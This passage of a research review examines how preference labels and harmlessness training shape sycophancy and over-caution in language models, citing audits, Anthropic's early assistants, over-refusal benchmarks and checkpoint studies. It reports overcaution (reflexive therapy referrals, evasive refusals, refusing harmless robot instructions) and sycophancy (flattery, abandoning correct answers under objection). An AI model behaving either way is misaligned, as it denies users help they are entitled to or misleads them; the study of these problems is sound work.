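| Gap, valid claims about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Gap, unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

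Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that advantage came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the claim that raters simply enjoy flattery. But if users in the data are mostly right, agreement and quality go together, and a reward model trained on these comparisons might learn to reward agreement even when a user is wrong.

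Chatbot Arena is the clearest exception. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF. The gap was also larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

Chatbot Arena voters asked questions on their own behalf, while Anthropic's crowdworkers played the part of a user. The contrast therefore fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues about people who rate answers to their own prompts. It is only weak support, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

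The results for Community Alignment suggest that a preference for undeserved agreement is not inevitable. Its annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer on several kinds of doubtful claim, and favoured it by 7.7 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. The researchers recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't favour agreement where users need correction.

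The audit graded only exchanges in which the user made at least one claim, so it would have excluded a bare question such as the patient's.

### Pairs that differ in one quality

In ordinary datasets, the warmer answer may also be longer or better informed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided much of this problem by making their own pairs of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to add one quality, such as flattery or vagueness, then rewrote that version to remove it. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in that quality. The team studied 100 questions for each of five qualities, and three people judged every pair.

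The flattery questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and four public reward models chose it at a similar rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers can use as judges in place of people, chose it about 75–85% of the time.

Reward models and people differed more over vagueness. Most of these questions came from research on language processing, and each vague answer made many broad statements instead of a few specific ones. The reward models favoured vague answers far more often than people did, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. Training with a reward model may therefore encourage vague answers even if raters don't like them.

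This preference may come from patterns that happen to accompany good answers. In 2,500 comparisons from the four reward models' training data, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where people would not. Across the rewritten pairs, the five qualities had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

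Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the version with the added quality was the rejected one. The models' average rate of disagreement with people across the five qualities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on a general benchmark for reward models changed little.

This audit comes closer than the others to comparing a candid answer with an equally accurate soft one. But its flattering answers keep the substance and add praise, so a rater who picks one loses no substance. Its vague answers leave out details, but about research methods rather than anything painful. A direct test would need two answers to the founder that are equally accurate, polite and specific. One would include the $30 loss, and the other would replace it with a pleasant true fact, such as the growth in sign-ups.

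### A reward model that includes harmlessness

The audits so far provide little evidence about harm labels. Sharma and colleagues used only helpfulness comparisons, and the other datasets mostly record which answer people liked better. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers discourages disempowering ones. Disempowering answers are those that could lead a person into false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

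Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user, for example, wanted a claim confirmed or asked what to do. The team kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 classified every answer as disempowering or not. The reward model chose among increasing numbers of these answers by best-of-N sampling. For comparison, one artificial selector avoided disempowering answers whenever possible, and another chose them whenever possible.

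If half the drafts for a prompt are disempowering, a selector that avoids such drafts whenever possible picks one only when every draft is disempowering. That happens 25% of the time with two drafts and 0.4% of the time with eight. A selector that chooses without regard to disempowerment picks a disempowering draft 50% of the time, however many drafts there are. The real reward model's results were much closer to the second selector's, and stronger selection did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers.

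This is evidence against a strong penalty on disempowering answers, because even a moderate penalty should have lowered their rate as the number of drafts to choose from grew. It is also evidence against a strong reward for them, although users in the same paper gave real disempowering conversations higher approval than average.

The test is also relevant to excessive caution. When a user handed a value judgement over to Claude, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but a refusal or a redirection to the user's own values did not. If harm labels had taught the reward model to score deflection far above direct answers, the rate of disempowering answers should have fallen. The reward model therefore had no strong overall preference for deflection, at least on these prompts.

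The flat result could still reflect two opposite biases that cancelled out. The disempowering category covers both emphatic validation of a user's suspicions, which is comforting, and firm verdicts about a partner or a plan, which may not be. The reward model may have scored comforting responses higher and firm ones lower. The researchers also tested a single reward model that combined several aims, so they could not separate the effect of harm labels from that of helpfulness labels.

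The classifier was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to answers with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best", and sometimes to answers with no apparent difference. Such errors could make the real reward model, which did not use the labels, appear to have no preference. They could not affect the two artificial selectors in this way, since both used the classifier's own labels. Because the prompts were synthetic and chosen to cause trouble, the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The experiment also did not compare a candid answer with a comforting one, so it does not show how this reward model would rank the two replies to the founder.

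### Whether labels record considered preferences

All of these audits assume that raters' choices reflect what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They accept that many choices are sound when one answer is clearly better. But they cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever came to mind. People also choose differently when a 10% mortality rate is described as a 90% survival rate. Raters might likewise rate the same prognosis differently depending on how an assistant words it.

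Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent individual raters were in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Harm labels can therefore depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps. The finding doesn't show that the removed raters were too cautious about candid advice, because raters judged how harmful prompts were rather than comparing answers.

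Raters can also be consistent and still favor comfort over information. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The second could choose the comforting answer to the founder every time and pass any test of reliability. Instructions can encourage the second interpretation. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) asked annotators to imagine being the user and to score each answer by how happy they would be with it. It also required them to mark the refusal of a reasonable request as an error, so the instructions discouraged deflection but left room for flattery.

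*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the further possibility that distressing or tiring work changes what raters reward. If many raters work under the same strain, their errors could lean in the same direction, and averaging their ratings would not remove the bias. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and includes a plan for testing it.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that raters hold many of their choices only weakly. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus and, after the swap, praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet.

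Participants could no longer see both answers side by side, so missing a swap doesn't prove that their first choice was random. But they agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with those labels 63% of the time.

Labeling errors harm a reward model most when the choice between two answers is close. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the reward model learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest difference left most of the signal intact. A stranger would probably find it hard to choose between two accurate, courteous answers to the founder, one that mentions the loss and one that doesn't.

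Language models that replace human raters have other weaknesses. Wu tested fifteen models as judges and put explicit social pressure on their choices. Among the thirteen with usable results, the median model gave way to that pressure 91% of the time.

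## What harmlessness and refusal training did to the models

Auditing labels can suggest what a model will learn, but not how it will behave after training. The most direct evidence on harm labels comes from Anthropic researchers, who trained assistants on these labels in 2022 and described what went wrong.

### Therapy for any displeasure

Early in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. The models recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. This behavior greatly limited their usefulness, and the researchers could still see traces of it in their final assistant.

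The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A preference model scored the assistant's replies throughout training, and the researchers compared these scores with the scores of replies that crowdworkers had judged. The assistant's scores rose to near the top of that range on provocative prompts but stayed in the middle on ordinary ones, where there was still room for improvement.

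The models probably learned harmlessness faster than helpfulness because it is easier to learn. To score well on a provocative prompt, a model only has to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that". Helping the founder takes arithmetic and judgement, and another founder's plan will need a different answer.

Results from Google fit this explanation. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and, in separate runs, on a helpfulness dataset built from Reddit votes. With standard RLHF, the smallest and biggest models both gave harmless answers 96.6% of the time, as judged by a larger model. But the smallest model's answers won about 6% of helpfulness comparisons against a baseline, while the biggest model's won 63%. The two scores aren't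 directly comparable, because an answer either passes or fails the harmlessness test, whereas a helpfulness comparison rewards every improvement. A plain refusal can therefore do very well on harmlessness and very badly on helpfulness.

### What the labels left out

Anthropic's method of collecting harm labels made the problem worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies so that researchers could explore the models' weaknesses thoroughly. Each choice also identified the less harmful reply, but the conversation continued from the more harmful one. Provocative conversations therefore tended to get worse from turn to turn, while helpfulness conversations tended to improve. Beyond the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

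Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that could explain its objection and perhaps talk the user out of the plan. Models could learn from the labels what to avoid, but not how to respond in this way. The team planned to have workers choose the best reply in future. In an early attempt, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply, which often led to errors in the data.

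Giving a frank prognosis takes a similar skill, because the subject is sensitive but the patient still needs a substantial answer. A model is unlikely to learn that skill from comparisons between reckless replies and refusals.

The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. By adjusting the balance, they could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or almost always engaged with them. The therapy habit therefore seems to result from a particular mix of prompts and not to be an unavoidable effect of harm labels.

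### How caution reaches ordinary requests

An experiment by Bai and colleagues helps explain how harm labels can affect ordinary requests such as the founder's. They trained preference models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from only helpfulness comparisons to only harmlessness ones.

A preference model trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which of two replies workers had found more helpful, meaning it tended to prefer the less helpful one, even for an ordinary request. A model trained only on helpfulness tended to prefer the more harmful reply to a provocative prompt.

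Training on both kinds of comparison worked much better, especially for large preference models. When the researchers made harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a preference model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

The researchers suggest that a mixed preference model may first classify the conversation and then apply the standard for that type. Larger models would do better because they more reliably separate reasonable requests from harmful ones. If this is right, the model could apply the harmlessness standard to the patient's question, because talk of cancer and death can resemble the sensitive material in the harmlessness data.

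Suppose a frank prognosis leads a bare referral to the oncologist by 3 points under the helpfulness standard, but trails it by 2 points under the harmlessness standard. If the preference model gives the harmlessness standard a weight of p, the frank answer's lead is

3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

The frank answer wins 88% of comparisons at p = 0.2, ties at p = 0.6 and wins 27% at p = 0.8. A preference model that correctly classified the question as ordinary would therefore score the frank answer higher, even with the same labels.

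Anthropic also trained some assistants on helpfulness comparisons alone and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the assistants trained on helpfulness alone, but those assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

Harmlessness training did not lower measured helpfulness in every test. In another test, crowdworkers compared the assistants' replies with those of professional writers, using requests the writers had made up. They preferred the assistant trained on both kinds of label to the writers 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only assistant 51% of the time. The researchers thought many of these requests were easy. All these comparisons measure how helpful the replies seemed to workers at the time, so flattering the founder could have improved an assistant's result.

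### What raters rewarded

In the follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wrote that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers thought that asking workers which reply was more harmless had probably produced many labels favouring evasion. Having workers pick the worse reply may have added to the effect.

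For the new paper's comparisons, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness ratings between assistants trained with and without harm labels was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The rating of the assistant trained on human harm labels also fell late in training. The researchers suspect it had become more evasive and workers were marking it down for this. If so, one line of instruction was enough to make workers penalize evasion instead of rewarding it. But Anthropic had also switched to workers from a different company, which may explain part of the change.

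The new assistants learned harmlessness from about 183,000 comparisons that a model had labelled by applying written principles. The researchers found that these assistants were virtually never evasive. The contrast with the earlier assistant suggests that the source of the harm labels matters, but the new assistants also started from a model that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the comparison assistants started from a pre-trained model.

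An assistant can also stop evading questions without giving useful answers. In one published example, a user asked for the best career path for a woman. The assistant trained on human harm labels replied that it was unable to respond. The new assistant recommended any career she was passionate about and listed fields from engineering to law, but this advice is too general to help anyone choose.

Training the new assistants for too long could also make them overly harsh in response to harmful prompts. It also led them to add stock reassurance to most of their replies to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reduced these problems by rewording some principles to discourage overreaction and by using many principles instead of one. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, it almost always assigned nearly all the probability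 to one option, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which produced better replies.

The harm labels seem to have rewarded visible opposition to harm, which a model could express by scolding as well as by being kind. The harshness is evidence against the simpler explanation that the labels taught models to be comforting. But both problems appeared with provocative prompts, so they are weak evidence of how the same assistants would treat the founder.

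Caution and comfort can also conflict. In another published example, a user whose husband hit them asked how to save the relationship. The assistant trained on human harm labels replied that saving it was not the user's job and that leaving was best for their safety. The new assistant also urged the user to leave. Both answers put the user's safety ahead of what the user hoped to hear.

Harm labels may therefore favour candour when the unwelcome advice is also the safe advice. A rater thinking about risk could approve of a reply that tells the founder not to resign yet.

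### What counted as harm

Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly relied on their own idea of harm, but some of their guidance favoured candour. In a message to regular workers, Anthropic suggested that they treat confident inaccuracy about vital information as harmful, and encouraged them to ask nonsense questions, such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to learn from these questions to contradict the user.

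The instructions for the helpfulness task also ranked substantive answers slightly above evasive ones. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight. A rough estimate with a caveat ranked above a bare statement that the assistant couldn't help, but the bare statement still counted as a good response.

The judge in the Google experiments had a more specific definition. Sidahmed and colleagues asked it whether an answer was offensive or discriminatory, aided a dangerous or illegal act, or gave sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". This wording closely follows Askell and colleagues' 2021 definition of harmlessness. An answer with no advice automatically passes the last test, but a frank prognosis could fail if the judge misclassifies its directness as a lack of modesty or care.

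The judge only graded finished models, so its instructions could not have caused deflection, but they could easily have hidden it. RLHF raised the biggest model's share of harmless answers from 75.5% to 96.6%, and the increase could look the same whether the model had learned to answer more carefully or to stop answering. The judge agreed with human labels on about 91% of a small sample, which is evidence that it applied the definition correctly, but not that the definition was sound.

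The 16 principles used to produce the labels in *Constitutional AI* give considerable weight to manners. Five favour the more polite, friendly or cordial reply, and one of those also favours the reply least likely to offend. Three principles disfavour preachy, accusatory or condescending replies, which would have discouraged harshness. None of the 16 refers to whether an answer benefits the person later.

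The earlier rewriting phase used a separate set of principles, one of which had the model look for anything unsuitable for young children. In a published example, the model revised its answer four times after being asked about stealing from a grocery store. The third version included a warning that theft was illegal. The model then wrote that talking frankly about illegality might be too intense for young children, and its final version only described stealing as wrong and hurtful.

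That is a single example, but it shows how a rule against harm can remove a useful warning for being unpleasant. More broadly, Bai and colleagues found that with each round of rewriting, the answers scored higher on a preference model for harmlessness and lower on one for helpfulness.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines harm to include discomfort. Its public dataset of about 167,000 preference comparisons sorts harm into 19 categories and three levels of severity. Psychological harm covers actions that lead to emotional distress or mental health issues. The lowest level of severity includes slight personal discomfort, and the examples of minor psychological harm are temporary work-related stress and everyday anxiety. Taken literally, this definition would make it harmful to tell the founder about the $30 loss, because it makes no exception for distress that later proves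 useful.

Annotators probably had few chances to apply the definition in this way. Language models wrote about 78% of the prompts, with instructions to produce harmful questions that an assistant should not answer. In one comparison, a user wants to spread false rumours about a neighbour who is running for mayor. One reply explains how to do it, while the other recommends openly discussing the neighbour's policies. Almost anyone would judge the second reply less harmful, for reasons unrelated to discomfort.

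Minor harm made up only 13.5% of the unsafe answers and was hard to identify. Ji and colleagues trained a model to detect how severe a harm was. It missed slightly more than half of the answers labelled as minor harm, and only about half of the answers it flagged as minor harm had that label. A developer who used such a model to screen ordinary advice could penalise candid answers unpredictably.

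Many of the dataset's comparisons have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so annotators can mark the same answer as both more helpful and more harmful. This could protect candour, because developers can see a conflict that a single overall preference label would hide, and decide how much to weight helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Over-refusal in recent models

Researchers often look for excessive caution in finished models by counting how many acceptable requests the models refuse. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) did this with 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a room with patients, a nurse and medical equipment. It received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication,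 and 270 harmless ones. A language model had written the harmless instructions by changing the purpose of the harmful ones while keeping their length and sentence structure as similar as possible.

On average, 54.4% of the models' responses to harmful instructions violated medical ethics, according to a judge model. The models also refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions. Of the 72 models, 44 refused less than 10% of them, but a few well-known models did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. A small Llama model had the highest rate, at 57%.

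Across all 72 models, violations and over-refusal were not significantly correlated (Spearman's ρ = −0.10, where −1 would mean that models with fewer violations always refused more). But the correlation was strongly negative among the seven Claude models (−0.89) and among the seven Gemini models (−0.82), so within each family, the versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

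Differences in ability could explain why the overall figures show no such trade-off. A weak model may obey harmful instructions and refuse harmless ones because it can't tell them apart, while a strong model may get both right. Comparing versions from the same developer removes some of these differences. But seven models is a small sample, and versions within a family differ in more than their safety training. The results are consistent with the trade-off but can't show that harmlessness training caused it.

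Refusals can come from a prompt as well as from training. Nakao and Takemoto put reminders to behave responsibly in the prompts of the 17 models with the highest violation rates. Violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and over-refusal did not change significantly overall. But one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

The over-refusal rate in this experiment counts only explicit refusals, not milder forms of caution. The judge scored each reply to a harmless instruction from 1 to 5. A reply that did the task but added needless warnings got a 2, one that did only part of it or asked for unnecessary human confirmation got a 3, and an explicit refusal got a 4 or 5. The researchers set the threshold at 4 because a hesitant reply might reflect confusion about what the robot could do.

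That is reasonable for a robot, but a similar threshold would miss much of what can go wrong with advice. An assistant that tells the patient everyone is different and buries the figure in qualifications has not explicitly refused. A developer could therefore reduce the over-refusal rate to zero by replacing every refusal with a vague answer.

A more basic difference is that the harmless instructions resemble dangerous requests, so to pass, a model has to recognize that they are acceptable. Carrying them out would disappoint nobody. The patient's request is plainly acceptable, but it is hard to answer because the answer is unwelcome. A model could therefore have a very low over-refusal rate and still avoid help that hurts at first.

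### Rewarding useful answers to sensitive questions

OpenAI's safe-completion method, which rewards safe and useful answers, resembles what Anthropic wanted from its "hostage negotiator". Whether it would favour a frank prognosis depends on how the grader rates the patient's distress. Suppose the frank answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and a referral to the oncologist scores 0.5. If the grader rates both as safe, the frank answer gets the higher reward. If it rates the distress as a moderate harm and halves the frank answer's reward to 0.45, the referral gets the higher reward.

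To measure deflection directly, researchers would have to check whether each answer contains the specific fact that the person needs, such as the range in months or the $30 loss, and whether a reader could find it among the qualifications. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues took a step towards this by writing 217 new test comparisons, some of which paired an evasive reply with a better one that was both harmless and helpful. These comparisons tested whether models could recognise the better reply, but did not measure how often assistants gave evasive ones.

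A penalty for deflection would also have to let an assistant admit that it doesn't know the answer. In one of Anthropic's earlier tests, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search, while the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Bai and colleagues considered the admission better, but their preference models strongly favoured the fluent explanation. If training penalised every referral, an assistant that knew too little about the patient's cancer might invent a survival figure instead of sending the patient to the oncologist.

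## At which stage of training sycophancy appears

Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage of training. Researchers can put the same questions to every checkpoint and see when a behaviour appears. The pre-trained (base) model comes first, then the checkpoints after SFT and after preference training, and finally the released model. If preference labels were the main source of sycophancy, most of it should appear at the preference training stage.

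### Three families of open models

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested this with three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The preference stage used a method related to DPO for SmolLM3, and DPO itself for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which then went through reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers.

The researchers used three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers mathematical and medical questions, and prompts push it towards a wrong answer, sometimes with claimed expertise or an invented paper. The score is how often the model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one. A 2022 benchmark by Perez and colleagues describes a person with a stated opinion and measures how often the model agrees with them, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice.

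| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
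| ELEPHANT average | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points.

The 92% figure sometimes understates the importance of the preference stage, because the base models already had high scores. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points at SFT and 7.2 at preference training, so more than a third of the rise came from preference training. OLMo 3's biggest gain on that benchmark, 11.7 points, came from the final stage of reinforcement learning.

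### Validation and indirectness in personal advice

The ELEPHANT results are the most relevant to the founder and the patient. They cover 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong, and 3,777 statements based on questionable assumptions. A judge model marked replies to the requests and posts for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. It marked replies to the statements only for acceptance of the framing.

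The base rows below include only coherent replies, which were between 15% and 48% of the total. The last row gives the scores of replies written by people.

| Checkpoint | Advice: validating | Advice: indirect | Advice: accepts framing | Reddit: validating | Reddit: indirect | Reddit: accepts framing | Statements: accepts framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 base | 36.9% | 36.9% | 90.7% | 14.4% | 7.3% | 92.0% | 76.6% |
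| SmolLM3 SFT | 80.0% | 86.8% | 91.1% | 61.4% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 78.3% |
| SmolLM3 preference | 75.5% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 51.7% | 69.2% | 90.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolLM3 released | 74.1% | 87.4% | 94.9% | 52.1% | 69.6% | 92.3% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 base | 47.1% | 58.8% | 93.9% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 95.9% | 86.2% |
| OLMo 3 SFT | 83.9% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 74.0% | 65.8% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| OLMo 3 preference | 89.5% | 87.7% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 83.9% | 70.5% | 86.9% |
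| OLMo 3 released | 88.7% | 89.8% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 87.0% | 74.3% | 86.4% |
| Tülu 3 base | 43.9% | 45.5% | 92.4% | 18.0% | 11.9% | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 64.9% | 90.2% | 95.9% | 55.6% | 67.2% | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| Tülu 3 preference | 61.2% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 51.1% | 82.8% | 91.0% | 88.2% |
| Tülu 3 released | 60.7% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 52.6% | 83.2% | 91.6% | 88.8% |
| People | 19.3% | 18.7% | 63.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 64.6% | – |

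Validation and indirectness increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in every model family. On the Reddit posts, for example, the share of indirect replies rose from about 10% to about 70%. The base models already commonly accepted the user's framing, and this changed much less during SFT.

Preference training then had mixed effects. It made OLMo 3's replies to the Reddit posts more validating (by 13.6 points) and more indirect (by 18.1), but also more likely to challenge the poster's framing (by 17.2). Tülu 3's replies became 15.7 points more indirect, while SmolLM3's became slightly more direct. If OLMo 3 treated the founder the same way, preference training would make it more likely to question the plan's assumptions, but also to hedge its advice.

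The ELEPHANT averages in the first table use only four of the seven measures, and indirectness on the Reddit posts is one of those left out. With all seven, preference training raises Tülu 3's average by 1.5 points instead of lowering it by 0.8, and raises OLMo 3's by 1.2 points instead of 4.0. The average effect is small either way, but some measures rise a lot while others fall a lot.

The researchers also asked for a one-word verdict on whether the poster was at fault, which leaves no room for hedging. OLMo 3 wrongly cleared the poster 88.4% of the time after SFT and 90.6% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate rose from 95.2% to 99.1%, while SmolLM3's fell from 81.7% to 54.2%. Part of SmolLM3's fall came from replies with no usable verdict, which the researchers counted as not sycophantic. The base models gave the same verdict on almost every post, so their scores don't measure sycophancy.

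It is harder to tell whether SFT made the models less candid. ELEPHANT's validation scorer can misclassify warmth as sycophancy, so some of the jump at SFT may reflect only the polite style it teaches, but the rise in indirectness is more worrying.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

A model can abandon a correct answer because a user's suggestion influences it strongly, or because it only slightly favored that answer initially. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each lineage included a base model and at least one model trained from it.

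Suppose a model gives Canberra an 80% chance of being the capital of Australia and Sydney a 4% chance. The gap measures the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

gap = ln P(own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)

Here the gap is ln(80/4), or 3.0. When the user adds "I think the answer is Sydney", the chances change to 60% for Canberra and 30% for Sydney, and the gap falls to 0.7. The push is the size of that fall, 2.3. Canberra is still ahead, so the answer doesn't change.

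A less certain model might start with 50% for Canberra and 25% for Sydney, a gap of only 0.7. The same push of 2.3 would put Sydney ahead by five to one, which Yao and colleagues call a flip. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but a count of changed answers would make the less certain one look far more sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also ranked sources much as the released models trained from them did. For example, a professor's statement had more influence than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The base and released models agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 comparisons, ten for each combination of lineage and dataset. Some of the influence did not depend on trust, since merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect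 of a professor's recommendation.

Later training made the models much firmer, with typical leads two to twenty times as large. Firmer models changed their answers less often in response to a suggestion in the prompt, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as strongly.

The result was different in conversations where the user replied to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and no alternative answer. The researchers could test only three base models, and these mostly kept their correct answers. Among equally firm answers, all the trained checkpoints changed theirs more often than their base models did. Even on the 20% of questions where their answers were firmest, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

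Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it was most frequent at the SFT checkpoint, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 lineage, it increased at each stage.

Sycophancy was worse when the user named an alternative answer. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", trained models switched to the suggested wrong answer on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12–52% of answers. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5's released model was the main exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

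People often object to unwelcome advice, so it matters whether an assistant gives way when they do. It might tell the founder about the $30 loss, then withdraw the warning as soon as the founder says it must be wrong. These tests used single-letter answers to factual questions, so they don't measure how often that would happen in a longer discussion of a business plan.

### Why the studies disagree about base models

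Earlier studies seemed to disagree about when sycophancy starts. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models and reported that instruction tuning (a form of SFT) increased it. The blogger nostalgebraist then ran the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found almost none.

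Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish deferring to a claim from giving way to an objection. Perez and Wei put the user's view in the prompt, and base models tend to follow it there. In studies of finished assistants, the user often objects after the model has answered. This distinction may also explain why base models have high SycEval scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The SycEval challenges name a wrong answer and often add support for it, and half of them come before the question, so they test deference to a claim at least as much as giving way to an objection. The distinction does not explain why OpenAI's base models differed from the others on the same opinion test.

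In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice prompts, including a user's suggested answer, irrelevant arguments and examples with wrong labels. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as often as the released model. OLMo 2 was the only family with checkpoints from the stages in between. Among questions the model could answer, its rate of switching rose from 5.3% to 57.7% at supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

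Gupta and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. In the base models, a user's suggested answer left a much clearer trace than the other cues, though it rarely changed the answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models register such a claim before they have any assistant training. But Yao and colleagues found that base models changed their answers more often than released ones when the claim was in the prompt, and Gupta and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different prompts and a different mix of cues, and neither determines which difference matters.

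### Preference training without human raters

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tests preference training as these three developers practised it, and none of them relied on human raters. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs used an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the preferred answer and one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. Tülu 3 also used a GPT judge, and SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data alongside answers from the two Qwen models.

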